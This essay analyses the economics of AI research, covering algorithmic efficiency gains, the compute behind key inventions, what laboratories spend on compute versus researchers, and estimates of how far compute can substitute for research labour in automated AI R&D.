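Researchers identified another gain that depends on scale, which came from correcting a mistake. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any budget increase into bigger models, partly because they had extrapolated from small experiments. Two years later, a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The two methods give similar results at the small scale OpenAI tested, but the results diverge as budgets grow.

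Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

It is therefore hard to separate the contribution of ideas from that of compute. The Transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 8 in small experiments and 77 at the budgets of 2017. The extra factor of about ten required both the invention and the larger budgets. Measured progress also depends on the starting point. If nobody had invented anything after the Transformer but training budgets had kept growing about fourfold a year, algorithms would seem to improve every year when the latest models were compared with an LSTM, but not when they were compared with the first Transformer.

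Cunningham and colleagues use a simplified formula to show what this could mean for forecasts. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, so multiplying *A* by ten has the same effect as multiplying *T* by ten. In an extreme alternative, capability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, the usual formula gives 1,000 and the alternative gives 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 multiplies the first result by ten but doesn't change the second, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. If the alternative were true, even brilliant researchers would soon stop making progress without more compute.

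They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods that suit large compute budgets because budgets were growing, and might look for methods that suit small ones if compute were fixed. The historical record can't settle this, because leading laboratories have never had to work for long without more compute.

The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The figure also depends on the choice of LSTM, and some earlier studies found that different network designs improve with scale at nearly the same rate. Transformers' growing advantage seems solid over the range tested, but its size at 2023 compute budgets is much less certain.

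### The compute behind the inventions

Even if better ideas explain much of the progress, finding them may take a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 inventions used to pretrain two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each invention, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the hardware's speed where he could.

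The table gives six of his estimates, with costs at the 2026 price worked out earlier.

| Invention | Purpose | FLOP | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | $18 |
| Transformer (2017) | The basic layout | 4 × 10^19 | $80 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the Transformer | 6 × 10^20 | $1,200 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size and data | 1.1 × 10^23 | $210,000 |
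| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Saves memory when the model runs | 1.6 × 10^23 | $310,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | $770,000 |

The Transformer paper used about 1/70 as much compute as the automated search that later produced the Evolved Transformer. Its published experiments would now cost about as much as twenty minutes of the hypothetical $500,000 researcher's time. The most influential invention in the list therefore depended very little on expensive experiments, though it took far more compute to show how good it was.

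Nine of the 36 inventions took a negligible amount of arithmetic. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked. But some needed many chips at once. A scheme for spreading training across processors, for instance, used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

Excluding those nine, the compute behind an invention rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on compute for a typical invention must have nearly doubled each year.

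Barnett then found that a government cap on researchers' compute, set at either the amount used to train GPT-2 or the speed of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of these inventions. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

That conclusion looks weaker for recent inventions. Under a cap of 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $2,000 at 2026 prices, 18 of the 36 could still have been developed, including seven of the ten from before 2020 but none of the eight from 2024. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median invention in 2028 to need 10^24 FLOP, or about $2 million at 2026 prices, and roughly 1,000 H100s. He accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress by then. He still considers them fairly low, because developers used 10 to 100 times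 as much compute to train the leading models of 2025.

His method could exaggerate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner. It could also understate the effect, because an invention counts as possible under the cap if the experiments in its original paper fit, even if others later needed far larger ones to show that it worked at scale. The Transformer easily meets this standard. But if nobody had been allowed to train anything bigger than GPT-2, its advantage, which grows with scale, would have mattered much less, and researchers might have kept improving LSTMs.

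The largest omission is failed work. The sample includes only inventions used in successful open models, and the totals leave out abandoned ideas and preliminary trials. The sample also excludes closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scales.

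## What do laboratories pay for computers and for researchers?

Repeating the experiments behind any one invention in Barnett's table would cost less than $1 million at 2026 prices. Leading laboratories nevertheless spend billions of dollars a year on research, and more than half of that appears to go to compute. Most of the rest goes to people, and outsiders find that spending much harder to measure.

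### Developing a model before 2024

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full development cost of four language models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Researchers, engineers and their managers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, which Cottier and colleagues thought was unusual, so about a third is a fair figure for the period. The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost from $4 million to $90 million.

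These figures include equity, meaning pay in company shares. Without it, the staff share falls to between 19% and 33%.

The staff costs are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues took the contributors named in each model's paper, guessed how much of their time they spent on it (typically 20%), and assumed a median cost of $330,000 a year per full-time person. They also charged each project only for the value its chips lost during the project. By this method, GPT-4's final training cost about $40 million, although the chips had cost about $800 million to buy. Renting the chips from a cloud provider would have cost about twice as much as this method's estimates, on average. If staff made up a third of a project's total cost, doubling the compute bill would reduce their share to about a fifth.

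### Recent accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported figures from audited documents. According to these figures, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. The 2025 total includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks most of that was for training models.

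That leaves $8.6 billion, or 45%, for everything else. Some of this may have paid for compute from other suppliers, but probably not much. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion, close to the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft that year for all purposes. Most of the $8.6 billion presumably went on people and data, though the published figures have no separate line for staff.

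Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, which leaves $2.8 billion for other research costs. The comparison between the two years is rough because the figures come from different sources, but it suggests that OpenAI's other research costs tripled in a year while its spending on research compute doubled. These figures show no sign that spending on computers is displacing spending on people.

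Anthropic released much more detail when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers took $2.38 billion of this. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion by the magazine's estimate, about five times as much as a year earlier. The company's own use includes Claude doing research work, so part of this compute spending already resembles spending on labour.

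Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but reported an adjusted profit of $4.08 billion before stock pay and some other items, so stock pay was at most roughly $5.3 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports about 5,300 employees. If each also earned $300,000 a year in cash, which is a guess, staff would have cost at most about $6.5 billion over the nine months, or a quarter of combined spending on staff and compute. This estimate covers the whole company, including sales staff and the compute that serves customers.

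Anthropic's compute bill is growing faster than its workforce. The number of employees rose about 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, while compute expenses for the nine months to September were 4.3 times those of the same period in 2025. Compute cost $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic has since signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). That $70.7 billion is almost three times Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute. Unless hiring or pay rises just as quickly, the share of spending that goes to staff will fall.

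Google DeepMind's spending is harder to assess because it is part of a much larger company. Cottier and colleagues' estimate for Gemini Ultra gives some idea of its costs, but it is old and probably overstates the share spent on staff. Google's own chips cost it less than bought ones, which raises the staff share, and the Gemini paper credits 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

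Two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

| Laboratory | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
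| OpenAI | 2025 | $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft | No estimate |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including its own use of Claude | No estimate |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai's figure covers only compute from outside suppliers. Neither Chinese company's figure includes staff, so we can't tell from them whether a laboratory would use more people and fewer chips if researchers were cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and have asked laboratories to publish it.

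### Most research compute goes on other things than the final run

The last column of the table shows that laboratories spend little of the money on final training runs, which produce the models they release. Before a final run, researchers test changes on smaller models, generate artificial training data, and train some models that nobody outside the company uses.

To estimate the cost of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, Epoch AI priced the models OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the end of March 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, most of the roughly $500 million for all the final runs. At the top of every range, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D compute bill.

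The $5 billion total is also uncertain. It comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread some research costs over several years.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be at least 12%, close to Z.ai's.

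Denain and Wu also expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can copy methods that already work. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai fits less well. Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion, because they had only three companies to compare and the margins of error were wide.

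Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation, because chips in a final run are busy most of the time, while chips used for experiments often sit idle until the next job starts or someone fixes a bug. If final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as experiments did, the 10% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would have bought about 18% of the computation.

Even so, the large amount left over is evidence that people use compute to test designs as they develop AI. Researchers can't tell from theory which design will work, so instead of going almost straight to the final run, they pay to test their ideas, often at several sizes, since an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. Moravec had expected faster machines to help in this way, by letting researchers compare rival schemes.

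The budget also allows very little blind search. If OpenAI had spent the remaining $4.5 billion on projects the size of the Chinchilla experiments, at $210,000 each, it could have run about 21,000 of them. If they were chosen blindly, they would supply only about 14 bits of information, so researchers still have to rule out nearly all the possible changes before running any experiments.

The older estimate of the staff share, by Cottier and colleagues, assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's 2024 figures imply about ten times, which would make the compute bill larger and the staff share smaller. But much of the extra compute went to projects that never led to a released model, and the staff count also left out the people who worked on those projects.

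### Pay after the bidding of 2025

The $330,000 median is from before competition for researchers became extreme. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved to Meta, denied that he and his colleagues had received that much. The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years.

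These were offers to a handful of people, and much of the money was in shares. But ordinary staff have also become expensive. At the end of 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million across around 4,000 employees. That would come to $6 billion a year, which could account for much of the $8.6 billion of R&D spending that didn't go to Microsoft. Anthropic's stock pay over nine months was at most $5.3 billion, or about $1 million for each person it employed in September. If the actual figure was anywhere near that, a typical researcher there now costs well above Cottier and colleagues' median.

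Equity is hard to compare with a cloud bill because a company can issue shares without spending cash. The cost falls on existing owners, and its size depends on what investors think the company is worth. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI lost $8 billion in 2025, excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items. Including non-cash costs, its operating loss was $20.9 billion. A manager who worries about running out of cash may therefore consider researchers much cheaper than they appear in the accounts.

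### How many chips is a researcher worth?

At $2.50 an hour, $1 million buys 400,000 accelerator-hours, enough to run about 46 accelerators for a year. At the $3 an hour used in the earlier sums, it buys 333,000 hours, or 38 accelerators for a year. The same calculation for different levels of pay gives:

| Yearly pay | H100-hours at $3 | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $330,000 (Cottier and colleagues' median) | 110,000 | 13 |
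| $1.5 million (OpenAI's reported average stock pay) | 500,000 | 57 |
| $62.5 million (a quarter of Deitke's reported package) | 21 million | 2,400 |

At $2.50 an hour, the same pay would cover a fifth more chips. The uncertainty about pay matters more. Cottier and colleagues' 90% range for an ordinary researcher's pay is $210,000 to $690,000, which is equivalent to 8 to 26 chips.

The median researcher's annual pay is about one and a half times the cost of the Chinchilla experiments, and Deitke's is about 300 times that cost.

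### The next dollar

Which input is worth more to a laboratory depends on how much research another dollar spent on each would add, and that depends on how much of each the laboratory already has. Neither the totals nor the exchange rate shows this. A laboratory might spend three times as much on compute as on people and still gain more from another dollar spent on hiring than from another dollar spent on chips.

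As a rough example, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, or $2.2 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees. That would rent about 85 H100s per employee, and more per researcher, because many employees do other jobs. If a laboratory with 100 researchers and 8,500 H100s dismissed one researcher at the median pay, it would save enough to rent 13 more chips. It would lose 1% of its researchers and gain 0.15% more compute, which is a bad trade unless a 1% increase in compute is several times as useful as a 1% increase in researchers. If the researcher were paid $1.5 million, the savings would rent 57 chips, or 0.7% more compute, and the choice would be much closer.

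Very high pay can make sense by the same reasoning. If one researcher's choices made OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft for R&D 1% more productive, that would be worth about $106 million a year, more than Deitke's reported pay. The same gain at MiniMax would be worth $1.4 million. Companies with the most compute can therefore afford to bid the most for researchers. However, nobody has shown that an individual researcher reliably produces such a gain.

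The rental price can also understate what compute costs a laboratory. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so using chips for an experiment may mean giving up revenue. In the first half of 2026, it took in $6.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If the next chip earned as much as the average one, which is doubtful, a year of the median researcher's pay would equal the lost revenue from about two chips, instead of the rent on 13. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic also contracted for $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at a much higher unit price than under its long-term deals.

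At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly four times its operating expenses for the previous nine months. Its growth depends less on money than on how quickly suppliers can deliver chips and how many suitable people it can find.

A company can get more compute by waiting or by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so they can still rent capacity away from others while manufacturers make more chips. Experienced researchers take years to train, so higher pay this year mostly moves them from one laboratory to another, and some refuse to move. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, had turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though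 Meta disputed the description. He joined Meta about two months later, and neither side has made the terms public.

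## Can more compute make up for fewer researchers?

Economists compare what chips and researchers add by using a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. In a bakery, the inputs might be ovens and bakers, and the output might be loaves. In AI research, the inputs are compute and people's work, and the output is research effort, which affects how fast algorithms improve.

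Most of the people who have tried to put numbers on the question use the same formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *F* is research effort, *K* is research compute, and *L* is labour, the amount of work researchers do. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), sets how easily one input can replace the other. Doubling both inputs always doubles *F*. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, because it would require dividing by zero, so economists use the value it approaches as σ nears 1, K^γ × L^(1−γ), called the Cobb-Douglas function.

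Two brands of flour have a high σ, because a baker who runs out of one can use the other. Ovens and bakers have a low σ, because one baker with a hundred ovens can't fill them. To see the difference in numbers, suppose γ is 0.5 and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of research effort. It then buys a hundred times as much compute:

| σ | Research effort with 100 units of compute and 1 of labour | Research effort with 100 units of compute and no labour |
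|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 32 |

At a σ of 0.5, research effort can never reach 2, however much compute the laboratory buys. At 1 there is no ceiling, but doubling research effort takes four times the compute, and research effort is zero without researchers. In this model, compute alone is enough only if σ is above 1. At 2.58, researchers hardly matter once compute is plentiful. Even a laboratory that dismissed all of them and bought no new chips would keep about a third of its research effort, which is hard to believe.

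### Four laboratories, two answers

Nobody can measure research effort directly, but economists can watch how firms respond to prices. If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible will buy more compute per researcher. At a σ of 2.58 it will buy six times as much per researcher, at 1 twice as much, and at 0.5 only 1.4 times as much. So if *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute, σ is the slope of a straight line:

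ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted this line to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The data covered 27 firm-years (each is one firm in one year) between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster. The slope was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

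They then tried a second version, because a FLOP may yield less research as models grow. A laboratory about to train a huge model wants to test its ideas on fairly large ones, and those tests need more compute as the final model gets bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. If both grow tenfold, the laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. Their estimate of σ was −0.10. The model rules out negative values, but the margin of error easily includes zero. A value of zero would mean that more experiments are useless without more researchers, and vice versa.

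The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. If the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the training compute of the largest model grows a hundredfold, an experiment that uses 1% of that training compute costs ten times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout this period. In the first version, they seem to be buying more compute because it got cheaper, whereas in the second they seem to be paying more for experiments they can't do without.

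### Why neither estimate settles it

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every firm in every year. Epoch AI's figures for the same year, given earlier, imply a ratio of research to training of about nine to one. A wrong fraction would not matter if the true one never changed, but nobody knows whether it did.

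The assumption is more damaging in the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show how laboratories would respond if it did. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of σ depends on how the number of employees moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

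They also argue for the second version because, if the first were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the slope. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so accounting for training compute would probably have changed the slope whichever version was correct.

Other inputs involved guesswork too. Company accounts gave total staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The remaining wages are estimates from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales staff, and the chips each firm was using had to be guessed.

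The first result also changes with the method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and the margin of error includes 1. Whitfill and Wu write that they found substitutes in every check of the first version, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ was 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

During the same decade, researchers also discovered that bigger models reliably work better. That discovery would have led laboratories to buy more compute per person even if prices had stayed the same, and the first version would count this as substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such problems by using local wages instead of each firm's own pay, and got similar results. But using local wages wouldn't remove the effect of a discovery that every laboratory knew about.

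None of the four firms ever came close to having no researchers, so the figure of 32 in the table comes entirely from extrapolating the formula far beyond Whitfill and Wu's data. Whitfill and Wu, now writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, call their earlier findings inconclusive.

### What budgets reveal

We can use a laboratory's budget to answer the more limited question of how much a small increase in each input would help. Suppose the laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff. Then 1% more compute costs $600,000, and 1% more staff costs $400,000. If the managers have divided the money well, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whether it is spent on compute or staff, so the extra compute must add one and a half times as much as the extra staff. Increasing both inputs by 1% raises research effort by 1%, so 0.6 percentage points must come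 from compute and 0.4 from staff. These numbers, 0.6 and 0.4, are elasticities, the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input, and they equal each input's share of spending.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if managers have divided the money badly, the budget shares still show what the managers believe. The shares can also mislead when something other than money limits a laboratory. If it can't get enough chips, being able to spend another dollar on compute would help it more than its budget suggests.

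Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used this reasoning to explain why AI has advanced much more slowly than computers. Computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. In American R&D organisations generally, payroll takes about 80% of the value they produce, which leaves an output elasticity of 0.20 for equipment. In ten years, computing power doubles five times, a 32-fold increase. Since 32^0.2 is 2, output would double over that period if the number of researchers stayed constant. With actual employment figures, their model accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents.

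It does worse on performance. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing, which they had assumed was constant, was growing. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The figure of 0.20 is also a poor guide to a leading AI laboratory, because it comes from R&D organisations that spend mostly on people.

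Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, measured how much 136 published results in image classification and object detection from 2012 to 2021 improved on the standard models of their time. They compared each improvement with the compute used for the model and the skill of the team. They estimated skill with a neural network trained on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and its journal's standing from its authors' track records.

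Doubling the compute was associated with 11 to 13% faster progress, and doubling the team's skill with 21 to 23%. A firm that divided its money accordingly would spend about 34 to 37% on compute. Analysing the two tasks separately gives a range of 29 to 44%. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for 3 to 20% of research spending.

The table uses these estimates to show how much more compute a laboratory that loses researchers would need to keep its research effort the same if σ is 1. It includes OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025, counting the payments to Microsoft as compute and everything else as labour. It also includes an elasticity of about two-thirds, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) use in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

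| Basis | Compute's share | Compute needed after losing half the researchers | Compute needed after losing nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 20% | 16× | 10,000× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, both tasks | 34–37% | 3.2–3.8× | 49–83× |
| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | 55% | 1.8× | 6.6× |
| Ho and Whitfill | 67% | 1.4× | 3.2× |

The higher shares seem more relevant to a leading laboratory today. If they are right, such a laboratory could plausibly replace half its researchers' contribution with less than twice the compute. The last column is much less reliable, because a budget can be used to estimate the value of small changes but not whether σ is 1.

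Besiroglu and colleagues did test that assumption, and their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, slightly higher for image classification. This is the best direct evidence that compute and researchers are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. However, their method relied on an approximation that is most accurate when σ is near 1, so its estimates would be less reliable if the true value were far from 1. They also counted only the compute used for published models, not for failed experiments. And skilled teams may get better results for reasons that don't appear in their publication records, such as access to better data.

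### Three imaginary companies

Most people would expect a company with plenty of chips but very little researchers' time to do badly. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) built an argument on this intuition in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagined three companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
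| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading laboratory | Like a leading laboratory after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years of compute | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think fifty times faster than people. To them, a year would feel like fifty, and the chips would seem fifty times slower.

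Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. They argued that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess was twentyfold. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster, has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

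The production function offers one explanation. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that large teams lose a lot of effort to coordination, and with their allowance for this, SlowCorp has about 160 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 160 times more. Leaving out differences in quality and setting γ to 0.5 gives:

| σ | SlowCorp's progress relative to NormalCorp's | AutomatedCorp's progress relative to NormalCorp's |
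|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/80 | 2× |
| 0.9 | 1/18 | 9× |
| 1 | 1/13 | 13× |
| 2.58 | 1/3 | 55× |

SlowCorp's loss and AutomatedCorp's gain match only when σ is 1, which is also where the results come closest to Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses. If σ is 0.5, SlowCorp loses a lot and AutomatedCorp gains very little. Both can be true because NormalCorp starts with a balanced mix of researchers and compute, as a sensible firm would. Greenblatt and Lifland considered this objection and compared it to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of its water will lose most of its crop but one with a hundred times more will gain little.

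They doubted that the comparison applies to AI. The compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, they wrote, and research didn't stall at either end of that range. Firms also can't buy employees who think faster, so today's mix of compute and thinking speed isn't necessarily balanced. They imagined aliens who are fifty times slower than people and no better than today's median researcher. If these aliens ran the same thought experiment, moving to something like NormalCorp would be a huge gain for them.

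One reader replied that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, and that their number didn't grow ten-million-fold. If nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the extra compute might have stopped helping long ago. Greenblatt answered that a company with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to that model's size. In one example, the company would use a thousandth of the training compute, a loss he equated to a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

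The reader thought this was plausible but doubted that a laboratory can learn everything from small experiments. Models the size of GPT-2 may be too weak to use tools or reason step by step, in which case training more of them would not help a laboratory discover such methods. This seems to me the better reply.

### Is there a hard limit?

If σ is below 1, the formula limits how much research effort can grow when only compute or only the number of researchers increases. With γ at 0.5, increasing either one without limit while the other stays at today's level would multiply research effort by no more than 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

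| σ | Largest possible speed-up from one input |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | 102× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI systems from accelerating AI research on their own. It cited the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and machinery in American factories. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued the opposite in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He asked how far unlimited research labour could go with a fixed supply of chips. This is the reverse of replacing researchers with compute, but both depend on the same σ.

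Davidson's simplest objection is that factories are a weak guide to AI research. The studies behind such estimates typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to machinery differs by about a factor of two, while a forecast about automated research may need to extrapolate across many powers of ten. The studies also measure what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become cleverer or faster. Davidson cited a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

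Substitution also takes time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well until it reorganises, and studies over longer periods find a higher σ. Davidson suggested that very fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. That could be true of the thinking, but they would still need to test the new methods on the same chips.

He also thought that a maximum speed-up below 10 was implausible, and one below 30 doubtful, because a laboratory with unlimited researchers of the highest quality could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the bad ones early and optimise every piece of software. These are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

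Davidson's most interesting argument is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The usual reply is that this doesn't allow more near-frontier experiments, because their size is set relative to the largest training run. Davidson answered that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, as it should have if these experiments were essential.

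That is hard to reconcile with a σ close to zero, and it also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number stayed constant. But some of the algorithmic progress in those years depended on growing training budgets, as the earlier comparison of Transformers with LSTMs showed. Larger budgets may have hidden a slowdown that would appear if compute stopped growing.

Finally, Davidson argued that the formula describes a process limited by its weakest link, while AI research might have several independent routes to progress and need only one that uses little compute. He concluded that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, labour could grow by several powers of ten before reaching the compute limit. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that automated research could increase effective training compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, at least 100,000-fold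 within a year on existing hardware.

Even if Davidson is right, his arguments give less support to the idea that chips can replace researchers, because most of them describe how thinking can save computation, for example by choosing a better experiment or learning more from a small one. Computation can also save thinking, as when a laboratory tries every setting of a training run instead of working out the best one, but somebody still has to decide which settings to vary. A single σ can't represent this difference because it applies equally in both directions.

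### An experiment that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results. Random assignment would solve the main problem with existing estimates, because a team's compute would no longer depend on prices, talent or the laboratory's recent discoveries. Ho and Whitfill also call for randomised compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomised trials.

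The teams would need very different amounts of compute. With γ at 0.5, a team that lost half its compute would do 67% as much research if σ were 0.5, 71% if it were 1, and 73% if it were 2.58. Research output is so hard to measure that nobody could tell these apart. With a tenth of the compute, the figures would be 18%, 32% and 46%. A laboratory could run this version by taking compute away from some teams, without buying any chips. It would need to test several levels of both compute and researchers, since a single comparison can't distinguish a low σ from a high γ.

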